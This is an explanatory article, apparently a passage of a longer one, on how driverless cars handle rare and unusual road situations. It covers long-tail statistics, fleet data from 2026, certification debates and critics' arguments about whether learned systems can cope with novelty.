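# Self-Driving Cars in Unusual Situations and the Case for Independent Certification

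## How a driverless car drives and who vouches for it

A driverless car operates with no human driver on board. Its hardware and software, called the automated driving system, do all the driving, so no person has to watch the road or take over at once. Companies use these cars mostly as taxis, often called robotaxis, which passengers order through a phone app. The two largest operators are Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, and Apollo Go, which belongs to the Chinese internet company Baidu.

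The technology took a long time to reach the public. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered a million dollars to any team whose vehicle could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert on its own. The best entry travelled just over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Google hired engineers from those teams, began its own project in 2009 and later turned it into Waymo. The cars now handle ordinary traffic routinely. They have more trouble with a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a lane that was coned off an hour ago. Engineers disagree about whether better software can solve these problems, and regulators disagree about who should judge whether a car is safe enough in the meantime.

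### One driving decision, step by step

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 miles per hour on a two-lane city street. A delivery van has stopped in the lane ahead, and a cyclist is riding between the car and the van. The cyclist may swing out around the van or stop behind it. The car can slow down and follow the cyclist, or pull out now and pass both.

Driving begins with sensing. Cameras record colour and shape, so the car relies on them for signs, traffic lights and the van's hazard lamps. Lidar measures distances to within a few centimetres by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Radar also measures distance, and it gets an object's speed directly from the change in frequency of the returning wave. Makers differ over how many of these sensors a car needs. Waymo uses all three, while Tesla relies on cameras. Many systems also match the sensor data against a detailed stored map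 to work out which lane the car is in and where the kerbs and traffic lights should be.

Next the software has to recognise objects. Nearly all systems do this with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by running the network on examples that people have labelled ("cyclist", "van") and adjusting the numbers until the network's answers match the labels. On the road, the network turns raw sensor data into a list of objects, such as a stationary van of a certain size or a cyclist 18 metres ahead moving at four metres per second. An object that fits no category can still get onto the list as an obstacle, because lidar pulses bounce off a fallen mattress as well as off a car. But the list may then give no good indication of what the object is or how it will behave.

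The third step is prediction. A second network takes the road layout and the recent movements of everything on the list, and produces several possible paths for each road user over the next few seconds, each with a probability. Training this network needs far less human labelling, because a recording of traffic already shows where the cyclist went a few seconds later. The output covers movements that are likely based on what cyclists did in the recordings.

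In the planning step, the software draws up many candidate trajectories, each a path plus a speed at every point along it, and gives each a penalty. Danger adds a great deal to the penalty, while delay and hard braking add less. A common method weights the penalty for each possible outcome by its probability and picks the trajectory with the lowest total. In an invented example, passing at speed has a penalty of 100 if the cyclist swings out and 1 if the cyclist stops, while slowing down has a penalty of 5 in either case. If *p* is the probability of swinging out, the expected penalty for passing is 100*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which exceeds 5 whenever *p* is above about 4 per cent. So the car should slow down even when the cyclist will very probably stop. But it would pass if the prediction network estimated the probability of swinging out at 3 per cent and slow down if the estimate were 6, and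 a network with few examples of such an event has little basis for either estimate.

In most planners, engineers supplement the cost function with fixed rules that reject any trajectory that would, for instance, run a red light or pass too close to a pedestrian.

The last step is control, which turns the chosen trajectory into a steering angle and a braking or motor force. The controller compares the car's actual position with the planned one and corrects the difference. A typical system repeats the whole sequence around ten times a second, so a car travelling at 30 miles per hour moves about 1.3 metres between rounds. The decision about the cyclist is therefore provisional. If the cyclist puts a foot down, the probabilities change within a few rounds and passing becomes the better option.

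The steps differ in how much of each is written by hand. Recognition and prediction are learned from data. Control is mostly hand-written, using equations that engineers have applied for decades in aircraft and factories. Planning varies most between designs. Early planners used almost entirely hand-written rules and scoring formulas, while newer ones often use a network to propose or score trajectories and keep the hand-written rules as a check. When something goes wrong, an engineer can read a faulty rule and change it, but to repair a learned step, the company has to collect or simulate examples of the situation it mishandled, retrain the network, and retest it on everything else, because retraining may have altered behaviour that was fine before.

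An end-to-end learned system replaces most of this chain with one network that takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory. Its developers train it largely on recordings of people driving, adjusting it until its trajectories resemble the human drivers', and may then train it further in simulation. Tesla and the British company Wayve are the best-known developers of this approach. Its attraction is that the network can use details such as the cyclist's glance over the shoulder, if it has learned to do so from its training data. In a system built from separate steps, the planner receives only what the designers put in the list of objects, so it never receives the glance if the list has no entry for it.

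Mistakes are harder to trace in a single network than in a system with separate steps. After a collision in a car with separate steps, an investigator can find out whether the software missed a cyclist, predicted the wrong path or planned badly despite a correct prediction. A single network may leave no intermediate record, so the investigator has to infer the cause by rerunning the scene with small changes. The two designs have been becoming more alike. Developers can train one network as a whole and still have it produce a list of objects and predicted paths as an intermediate step, and they can add a hand-written safety check after it.

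### Levels, operating domains and fallbacks

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 1 the car assists with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both. At both levels, which are known as driver assistance, a human remains the driver and must supervise throughout. Tesla has sold a driver assistance product under the name Full Self-Driving, though its users must keep watching the road. Automated driving systems begin at level 3, where the system does all the driving in certain conditions and a person in the driver's seat must take over after a warning. At level 4 the system also drives only in certain conditions, but nobody has to be ready to take over. At level 5 it would have no limiting conditions. Today's driverless taxis are level 4, and nobody operates a level 5 car.

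The levels specify only who is responsible for which part of the driving, so they don't rank cars by skill or safety. A level 4 shuttle that drives slowly around a car park may have much simpler software than a level 2 car on a motorway.

The limiting conditions make up the operating domain, which technical texts call the operational design domain. It covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed the system. One company's domain might be the surface streets of a particular city, by day and night, in anything short of heavy snow. The operator can change the domain, and narrowing it is the quickest way to deal with a weakness. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo stopped using freeways in November 2026 after repeated incidents at closed lanes. A company can mark freeways as off limits on a map, but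 it is much harder to exclude street parties or burst water mains, because no map shows where they will occur.

When a car cannot continue because a sensor has failed or the software cannot interpret the road ahead, it needs a fallback, such as stopping or pulling over. At level 3, the person in the driver's seat can carry out the fallback. A driverless car has to do it alone, and the right manoeuvre depends on the place. Stopping at the kerb of a quiet street harms nobody, but stopping in a live freeway lane or across the entrance to a fire station creates a new danger.

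Before it comes to that, many driverless cars can get remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives advice or confirmation while the car controls its own motion. The car might send camera images of a half-blocked street and a request to confirm whether a lane is closed. The assistant answers or marks a route around the obstruction, and the driving software works out how and when to follow the advice. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes over a radio link, which depends far more on a fast, unbroken connection. Because of remote assistance, a company's record in unusual situations partly reflects the work of its staff. The value of this assistance is limited by the software's ability to detect when it needs help, since a car that misreads a closed lane as open may not send a request.

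### Who declares a vehicle safe

Governments have two main ways to decide whether a vehicle may be sold or driven on the road. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the vehicle meets the legal standards. The United States uses this system, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and generally steps in afterwards, through investigations and recalls. A recall of a driverless car is often just a formal defect notice followed by a software update, so the car may never visit a workshop.

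Under type approval, which the European Union uses, an authority must approve a vehicle design before anyone may sell or use it. The maker submits the design and test results, and after approval can build any number of vehicles that conform to the design. This works well for brakes and headlamps, which don't change after testing, but driving software may change every few weeks, and each change raises the question of whether it is still the design that the authority approved.

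Third-party certification is a formal judgement of safety by a body that is neither the maker nor the operator. In shipping, classification societies such as Lloyd's Register have long inspected ships against published rules, and insurers want to see the result. Certification can overlap with type approval, because an approval authority may leave the testing to an independent laboratory. But it can exist where no law requires it, if customers, cities or insurers refuse to deal with an operator that has no certificate.

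### Driverless service in late 2026

Waymo's service grew quickly over the year. In February, Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. The next month the company announced 500,000 paid rides a week in 10 markets, twice the level of the previous April, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reported that openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the number of cities to 14 at the start of September. 商傳媒's *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports, put the number at 15 by the end of October. A city can be counted before everyone there can get a ride. Waymo let people into the San Diego and Tampa services gradually, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced only in mid-October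 that anyone could hail a car.

Operators' trip reports to California's Public Utilities Commission are a second source of data on the same service. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the September data, about 357,000 a week and the most in any month so far. The cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove. Miles are a better guide than rides to how often a car meets other people on the road, since an empty car can still hit a pedestrian. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported that Waymo's September safety data covered 271 million driverless miles. A month later, Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, put the total above 300 million.

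Recall filings give the best public count of vehicles. Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 each covered 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers took to be the entire fleet. A recall that NHTSA (2026) acknowledged in May had covered 3,791. If the May and November recalls each covered every Waymo car, the fleet grew by about 700 in half a year. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported a target of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, which would mean adding more than a thousand a month.

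Apollo Go is comparable in distance, though its figures are harder to interpret. According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a summary of Baidu's results for the third quarter of 2026, the service was in 30 cities and logged about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) of automated driving in the quarter, and more than 390 million kilometres (about 240 million miles) in all by October 31. Those totals cover automated driving in general, so they may include distance with a safety driver at the wheel. *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says that some of the 30 cities have only test cars, while others have passenger service or fully driverless operation. Baidu is still testing in London, for example. Smaller driverless services include Amazon's Zoox in the United States, and Pony.ai and WeRide in China.

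Even an established service can shrink suddenly. Baidu began selling fully driverless rides in Wuhan in August 2022, and the city became its main testing ground. At the end of March 2026, a number of its cars there stopped abnormally, and Baidu suspended paid rides citywide. Some areas reopened over the following months. 虎嗅网 reported that in November the company was running road tests in one Wuhan district to prepare to resume commercial service in stages.

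## What makes a situation unusual

A situation is unusual for a driverless car if it is rare or absent in the data that developers used to train and test the driving system. A new combination of ordinary things also counts. The industry usually calls such a situation an "edge case". In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, insists that how common a situation seems to people is irrelevant. His team once found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or near roadworks. People can also label a situation unusual when it is routine for the system. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point out that one published classification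 lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operated only in traffic jams.

Koopman goes further, holding that any mistake not due to faulty equipment is an edge case by definition. That makes the term less useful, because if every mistake proves that the situation was unusual, nobody can test whether these cars do worse in unusual situations than in ordinary ones. It is better to judge how unusual a situation is by how well the data cover it, regardless of how the car performs.

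### Four things that are easy to confuse

Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that require drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. Few training sets are likely to contain such a sign. A car can often handle a rare object without identifying it, since it can brake for an armchair in the lane as it would for any other solid object. A rare sign is harder because the car has to interpret it.

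A situation can also be unusual because it combines familiar elements in a new way. Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on, but if a road worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Koopman uses these scenes to show that the only difference between them may be whether the foot of the pole is in the ground. A thousand familiar elements can form about 166 million groups of three. Most of those groups are harmless or never occur, but no company can collect examples of all the rest.

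A familiar scene can be unusual when its usual rules are suspended. On November 6, 2026, California Highway Patrol officers held traffic behind their cars on Interstate 280 to clear debris from the road ahead. Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars* how a driverless Waymo reached the stopped line, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and gave up when the officers closed the gap. The car had encountered police vehicles, queues and open lanes many times before. It is normally allowed to drive around an obstruction if there is room, but here the officers had overruled that.

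The fourth case is a situation outside the operating domain. According to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), an empty Waymo slowed down on April 20 but still drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo began narrowing the domain the same day, according to the recall report filed with NHTSA. It used weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions in which a car was more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. A sudden storm can still leave a car outside the domain, where it needs a fallback.

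A situation can be outside the domain without being unusual. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas where Waymo had allowed freeway driving, including Phoenix and Los Angeles County. When the company paused it in November, every freeway in those areas was outside the domain, but the software had as much freeway data as the day before. It is more dangerous when a situation is unusual but inside the domain. A hand-held stop sign on a mapped city street in fine weather is one example, because the car gets no warning from the place or the weather.

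Automatic detectors are better at some of these cases than others. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) ranks unusual scenes by how hard they are to detect. Faulty pixels are easiest, followed by changes of weather or place, unknown objects, and familiar objects in odd numbers, such as a crowd at a demonstration. The hardest are events that can be recognized only from a sequence of images. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as an observation whose probability under the training data is close to zero, and their detector examines one image at a time. Such a detector might well miss the police stop on Interstate 280, because each frame would look like ordinary congestion.

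### The long tail

The long tail consists of many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. To measure how much driving falls into it, Waymo's researchers ran an automatic filter over 6.4 million miles of driving logs, looking for difficult scenes such as those with debris, construction or special vehicles (Xu, Lin et al., 2025, *WOD-E2E*). The filter selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers rejected most of them, leaving about 0.03 per cent of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,000. At that rate, the 300 million driverless miles that Waymo had passed by autumn 2026 would include about 100,000 such miles. The true figure could be higher, because the filter relied on labels generated by software and could miss scenes that the software had mislabelled.

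The benefit of more driving depends on how many kinds of situation the extra miles contain. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, explained this to a NASA workshop by comparing two imaginary worlds, and the following example also compares two such worlds.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation, and a fleet meets each kind once per 100 million miles on average. It then meets a rare situation of some kind about every 10,000 miles. If the encounters are independent, the chance that the fleet has not met a particular kind after *T* million miles is e^(−*T*/100). After 100 million miles this is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, so about 3,700 kinds remain unseen. The average distance to the next new kind is then 100 million miles divided by 3,700, or about 27,000 miles. After 200 million miles, only 14 per cent of the kinds remain unseen, and the average distance to the next new one is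 about 74,000 miles.

Now suppose there are a million kinds, each of which the fleet meets once per 10 billion miles. The fleet still meets a rare situation every 10,000 miles, and the two logs would look almost identical for the first million miles. But doubling the distance from 100 million to 200 million miles now makes almost no difference.

| | 10,000 kinds | 1,000,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds unseen after 100 million miles | 37% | 99% |
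| Distance to the next new kind | 27,000 miles | 10,100 miles |
| Kinds unseen after 200 million miles | 14% | 98% |
| Distance to the next new kind | 74,000 miles | 10,200 miles |

Koopman calls this obstacle the heavy tail safety ceiling. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that a company might never reach acceptable safety by driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. His own version of the second world has 100,000 kinds of dangerous surprise, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, so a car meets one every million miles. A billion miles of testing finds about 1 per cent of them. If engineers fix all of those, the average distance between surprises grows from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

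A real fleet probably faces a mixture of more frequent and very rare situations, so extending the early trend can greatly overestimate later progress. Suppose half the encounters come from 5,000 more frequent kinds of situation and half from 500,000 very rare kinds. The distance to the next new kind then grows from 10,000 miles to about 18,000 over the first 200 million miles, but takes another 800 million miles to reach 22,000.

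Meeting every kind at least once takes longer still. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats this as the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards when each packet holds one random card. On average, a fleet would need to drive nearly a billion miles to meet all 10,000 kinds in the first world and about 144 billion miles to meet all one million in the second. For this reason, *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) expresses doubt that developers could afford to find enough of the unknown hazards if the tail is heavy, even with a methodical search.

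The arithmetic alone doesn't establish the sceptics' conclusion that learned systems will never cope with the unexpected. A car can meet a new kind of situation without crashing, since slowing down is a reasonable response to many new situations. The number of kinds depends on both how varied the roads are and how well the system generalises. If training on a fallen sofa prepares a car for any fallen furniture, hundreds of different situations count as one kind.

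### The curse of rarity

The example also assumes that engineers can fix a problem after the car has met it once. Neural networks usually need many examples, and dangerous events provide few. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), a commentary in *Nature Communications*, argues that this scarcity is the real difficulty, whether or not the events form a long tail. A child running out from between parked cars is a single, well-known kind of situation, so it hardly lengthens the tail, but it is so rare per mile that ordinary driving data contain very few examples of it.

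Liu and Feng's argument depends on the fact that training averages over a batch of examples each time it adjusts the network's numbers. They assume that only the safety-critical examples carry useful information, and that the adjustments from ordinary examples point in random directions and cancel out in the long run. Within one batch, those adjustments don't cancel exactly, so they add noise. Liu and Feng prove that if a fraction 10⁻ʳ of the data is safety-critical, the variance of the usual average is at least 10ʳ times that of an estimate that ignores the ordinary examples. When one example in a million is critical, *r* is 6 and the variance is at least a million times as large.

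The proof assumes that the size of the adjustment an example causes doesn't depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng say this is most nearly true at the start of training. A network that already handles ordinary traffic well makes only small adjustments in response to more of it, so the penalty later in training is probably smaller than the theorem suggests. But Liu and Feng also say that ordinary data in perception often outnumbers critical data by more than a million to one, while the standard methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios only up to about a thousand to one.

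The shortage of data on dangerous events also gets worse as self-driving cars improve, because a fleet that halves its rate of such events has to drive twice as far to record the same number. Liu and Feng suggest three approaches, which a company could combine. It could train mainly on rare events, including simulated ones. It could build models that generalise and reason better, as people seem to do when they learn to drive in less than a hundred hours. Or it could make dangerous situations less frequent, through defensive driving rules or sensors installed along the road.

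### Estimating what is still missing

Nobody knows how many kinds of rare situation there are, but a fleet's operator can use its log to estimate the chance that the next situation will be of a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

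An encounter whose kind appears nowhere else in the log would have been new even if it had come last. The share of such encounters is therefore a good guide to how often the next one will be new.

In the world with 10,000 kinds, a fleet has about 10,000 encounters in 100 million miles, and about 3,700 kinds appear exactly once. The estimate is 37 per cent, which matches the share of kinds still unseen. In the world with a million kinds, about 9,900 of the 10,000 encounters are with kinds that appear only once, and the estimate is 99 per cent. So a company could tell the two worlds apart after 100 million miles without knowing how many kinds exist. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) proves that the mean squared error is at most 5/(*n* − 2) for *n* encounters, however many kinds there are. With 10,000 encounters, the typical error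 is at most about two percentage points.

The guarantee holds only if each encounter is an independent draw from an unchanging mix of situations. Driving breaks both conditions. The mix changes when a service opens in a new city or goes through its first winter there. Independence fails when one cause affects many cars together. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* mentions the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which left hundreds of Waymo cars stalled. If 300 cars each log a dark traffic light in the same hour, the total number of encounters rises by 300 without adding any one-offs. The estimate therefore falls, even though the fleet has met only one new kind of problem.

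The estimate also depends on how finely people divide situations into kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied related calculations to motion sensors worn on the body. One set of recordings covered 14 activities. Separating these by sensor angle gave 44 kinds, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. A company that wanted a reassuring figure could get one by sorting its encounters into a few broad kinds. Anyone comparing two fleets would first need to set the same categories for both, and would also have to find the encounters that the cars failed to detect.

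Even a sound estimate applies only to the next encounter. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that forecasts become unstable when they extend as far ahead as the data extend back, so 100 million miles of logs are a poor basis for predicting the next 100 million. The estimate also doesn't account for severity, so a new kind of parked trailer counts as much as a new way to hit a pedestrian unless someone weights the kinds by risk, as Pal and colleagues propose.

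### Three meanings of matching a human

People who ask whether driverless cars can match human drivers may have any of three standards in mind. The cars could cause less harm than people across all driving, do no worse than people across unusual situations as a group, or do no worse than people in every kind of unusual situation.

Invented numbers can illustrate how the three standards differ. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious injuries over a certain distance, 90 in ordinary traffic and 10 in unusual situations. A driverless fleet that causes 40 in ordinary traffic and 12 in unusual situations over the same distance does much less harm overall but is worse in unusual situations. If it causes 8 in unusual situations instead of 12, it is better on both counts. But if 3 of those 8 injuries happen at stopped school buses, where human drivers caused 1, the fleet still fails the strictest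 standard.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a more extreme case: road deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They doubt that the public would accept this, and argue that reducing overall harm is necessary but not enough. Their standard adds, among other things, that risk should not shift onto vulnerable groups and that the software should not drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person. They point out that courts already judge people this way, so a driver with a spotless 40-year record is still liable for running a red light and hitting someone. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, likewise calls a reduction in net harm "only the starting point".

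The strictest standard is unattainable if applied literally. If each of a million kinds of situation occurs once per 10 billion miles, nobody will have enough data on either people or software to compare them on each one. Human drivers would fail the standard too, since almost everyone is worse than average at something. The standard makes more sense for situations that people can name in advance and that happen often enough to count, such as school buses, emergency scenes and roadworks.

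Even then, the comparison has to be with how people actually drive, which may be worse than the law requires. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, describes how a robotaxi in Austin illegally passed a school bus stopped with its red lights and stop sign showing on January 12, 2026. Three human-driven vehicles passed the same bus.

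## The argument that learned systems cannot cope with novelty

Some well-known researchers argue that training on data does not prepare a car for the unexpected in the way that living in the world prepares a person. None of them sets the reasoning out formally, but their essays and interviews fit together into one argument:

1. Roads never stop producing new situations.
2. A learned system is reliable only near its training data.
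3. People cope with new situations by common sense and causal reasoning, which learned systems lack.
4. The resulting failures are frequent or grave enough to matter.
5. Therefore, learned systems cannot match human drivers.

This argument comes mostly from five people. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre and has advised NHTSA on safety. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. Rodney Brooks spent decades building robots at MIT and at his own companies. Steve Shwartz is an AI researcher turned entrepreneur, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, studies abstraction and analogy. They emphasise different premises. Mitchell, for example, writes mostly about common sense, while Cummings writes mostly about how automation fails and who has to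 deal with the failure.

The conclusion also depends on whether "match" refers to performance in unusual situations or overall. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that the cars fall short in unusual situations. The cars fall short overall only if their failures there outweigh their gains in ordinary traffic.

### New situations without end

Everyone in this dispute expects roads to keep producing new situations. "No matter how much data these things are trained on, there's always something new," wrote Marcus in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* (2023), after a driverless car got stuck in concrete. In The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2021), Shwartz reasoned that there might be millions or even billions of edge cases, since the world has 1.4 billion drivers and everyone has at least one unusual driving story.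 That estimate is probably too high, because many of those stories must describe the same situations. His own examples are a deer on the highway, a flood and cars sliding on an icy hill, which a great many drivers have encountered.

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), Cummings adds that new kinds of car, bicycle and scooter keep appearing, and that a fleet moving to another city may encounter different buses. A system that once had good data on buses can therefore become unreliable without any change to its software.

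Brooks made this point in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017) with an example from Cambridgeport, his neighbourhood of narrow one-way streets in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One morning he drove to the T-junction at the end of his block and found that roadworks had closed the only street he could legally turn into. He had no legal option except to wait, so he drove the wrong way down a one-way street. He expected thousands of other neighbourhoods, perhaps millions, to have their own difficult situations.

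A commenter replied that developers would put every strange event into a simulator and test a thousand variants of it. Surprises would then become rare enough to live with, even if they never disappeared. "Humans fail at strange road situations all the time, and we deploy them," the commenter wrote. Brooks answered that he had trouble seeing where they disagreed. He thought engineers would solve all these problems, but that it might take thirty years in a neighbourhood like his.

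Human drivers also keep meeting situations they have never seen before, so new situations are a special problem for software only if it is worse than people at using what it has learned to handle them.

### Near and far from the training data

Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), says he has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the distribution of their training data but tend to break down outside it. In one early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. When given 1111, the network tended to produce 1110, whereas a person who had seen the same examples would expect 1111. Training had adjusted the connections to each output digit separately, and the last digit had always been 0, so what the network had learned about copying the other digits did not carry over to it.

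In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus applies the same idea to a car that crashed into an overturned double trailer. Koopman had explained in a Wall Street Journal video that the system had no training pictures of such a thing, whereas a person would have seen that something big was in the road. Marcus thinks a car needs an abstract rule, "don't run into big things", which would cover a trailer in any position. He compares it to the English past tense rule of adding "-ed", which lets people say that Yeltsin "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev without having heard the verb before.

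Most planners already include hand-written rules, and a rule like this one would keep the car away from the trailer as long as a sensor detected the trailer. So the example is a good argument for combining learned parts with written rules, but a poor one against driverless cars as such. The rule also has to take priority over the network's predictions. In March 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cummings's article, the lidar had detected the bus correctly, but a model's prediction, which assumed a bus of normal dimensions, overrode that data.

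Critics often say that neural networks can interpolate but cannot extrapolate. Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun challenged this in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021). They used a standard geometrical definition, which counts a new example as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training examples. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around a set of pins on a board. A few hundred scattered pins will enclose most of the board, so a new pin usually lands inside. But an image has a dimension for each number used to represent it, and with that many dimensions a new image almost always lands outside the hull.

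A rough calculation shows why. A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers. Suppose, unrealistically, that these numbers vary independently and that a company has a million training images. A new image can be inside the hull only if each of its numbers lies between the lowest and highest values at the same place in the training images. The chance of this is 1 − 2/1,000,001 for any one number, but only about e⁻⁶, or a quarter of one per cent, for all three million. Lying inside the hull is a much stricter condition, so the chance of that is even lower.

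Balestriero and colleagues rely on an older theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, it takes roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d* points, or about 11 trillion for *d* = 100, before a new one is likely to fall inside the hull of the rest. Real images are not scattered evenly, so they also checked standard image collections and found that new images nearly always fell outside the hull, even when they replaced the pixels with features that a trained network had extracted.

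Networks still classify most of those new images correctly. By this definition they extrapolate all the time, so the claim that they cannot is false. A sceptic can fairly object that the definition is too broad. An ordinary street scene slightly brighter than any in the training set is outside the hull, but nobody would call it a new situation.

A system can also fail inside the hull. In Koopman's example, one cluster of training data comes from dry days and another from wet days. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, but a road still damp after rain lies between them, and so inside the hull. A system with no examples from that gap may treat the damp road as completely dry, so the hull is a poor guide to where a system will fail.

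The sceptics need another measure of distance from the training data, one that predicts failures without depending on whether the system failed. Otherwise the claim that a system is "reliable only near its training data" is circular. Developers can test the claim directly, for example by removing every overturned vehicle from the training data and then checking how the system handles one. The result will depend on the network and on what else it has learned. In 2016 Marcus named snow and rain among the things that were hard for driverless cars, but by 2023 he thought they were less of a problem. In February 2026 Tech Brew asked Ed Olson, the chief executive of the driverless shuttle company May Mobility, about odd sights such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. He said that general-purpose vision algorithms do "a pretty good job" with them, and that human behaviour is harder.

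### Detecting the unfamiliar

A car does not have to handle every new situation well if it can detect that the situation is new, then slow down or ask for help. Koopman considers this detection a huge technical challenge because machine learning tends to be overconfident about edge cases. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Zhen Fang and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. It requires the algorithm's error to approach the lowest possible level as the training data grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs look like and however common they are, and proves that no algorithm can meet this standard in general.

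One reason a learned system may fail to recognise novelty is that the same input can occur in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes. Suppose that a certain blurred shape appears in 1 per cent of familiar scenes and 10 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and that a false alarm is as bad as a miss. If *α* is the share of all scenes that are unfamiliar, the car should flag the shape when 0.10*α* > 0.01(1 − *α*), or when *α* exceeds about 9 per cent. But the training data contain only familiar scenes, so they provide no information about *α*, and collecting more data of the same kind will not help.

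Fang and colleagues also proved that detection becomes learnable under added conditions. In one such case, familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the system is flexible enough to draw any dividing line between inputs. The number of possible digital images is finite because each image has a fixed number of pixels and brightness levels. In principle, a system could then collect every familiar image and flag all the rest. But there are too many possible images for anyone to gather that much data, so in practice a detector has to rely on further assumptions about which images resemble each other.

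Engineers can also reduce the overlap by giving the detector more information. A sequence of images can distinguish a police stop like the one on Interstate 280 from ordinary congestion, and radio messages from the police would make the difference even clearer.

The impossibility proof covers any learner, human or machine, that relies only on familiar examples and makes no assumptions about unfamiliar ones. People do better where their assumptions fit the world. The practical dispute is whether engineers can give a car assumptions that fit equally well.

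### Common sense and causes

Shwartz gives the usual example of common sense in driving, which is that someone who sees a ball roll into the street looks out for a child running after it. He wrote in 2021 that nobody knew how to build this kind of reasoning into cars "or into computers in general", so developers would have to anticipate every situation. Mitchell, in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), likewise argued that people rely on common sense when they meet the long tail of rare situations. Cummings wrote in 2023 that neither language models nor driving software can "understand" a situation, its context or the unobserved factors that a person would consider.

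The ball is a weak example, because a network can learn from recordings that children tend to follow balls. The same is true of some of the examples Brooks gave in 2017. He would stay behind a parcel van in a one-way street, since it probably won't stop again soon, but he would turn off to avoid a rubbish truck, which stops every few yards. He might sound his horn at a plumber's van, but never at a car outside a home for the elderly. These situations occur daily on thousands of streets, so a system with enough data could learn the right response to each without understanding why it is right.

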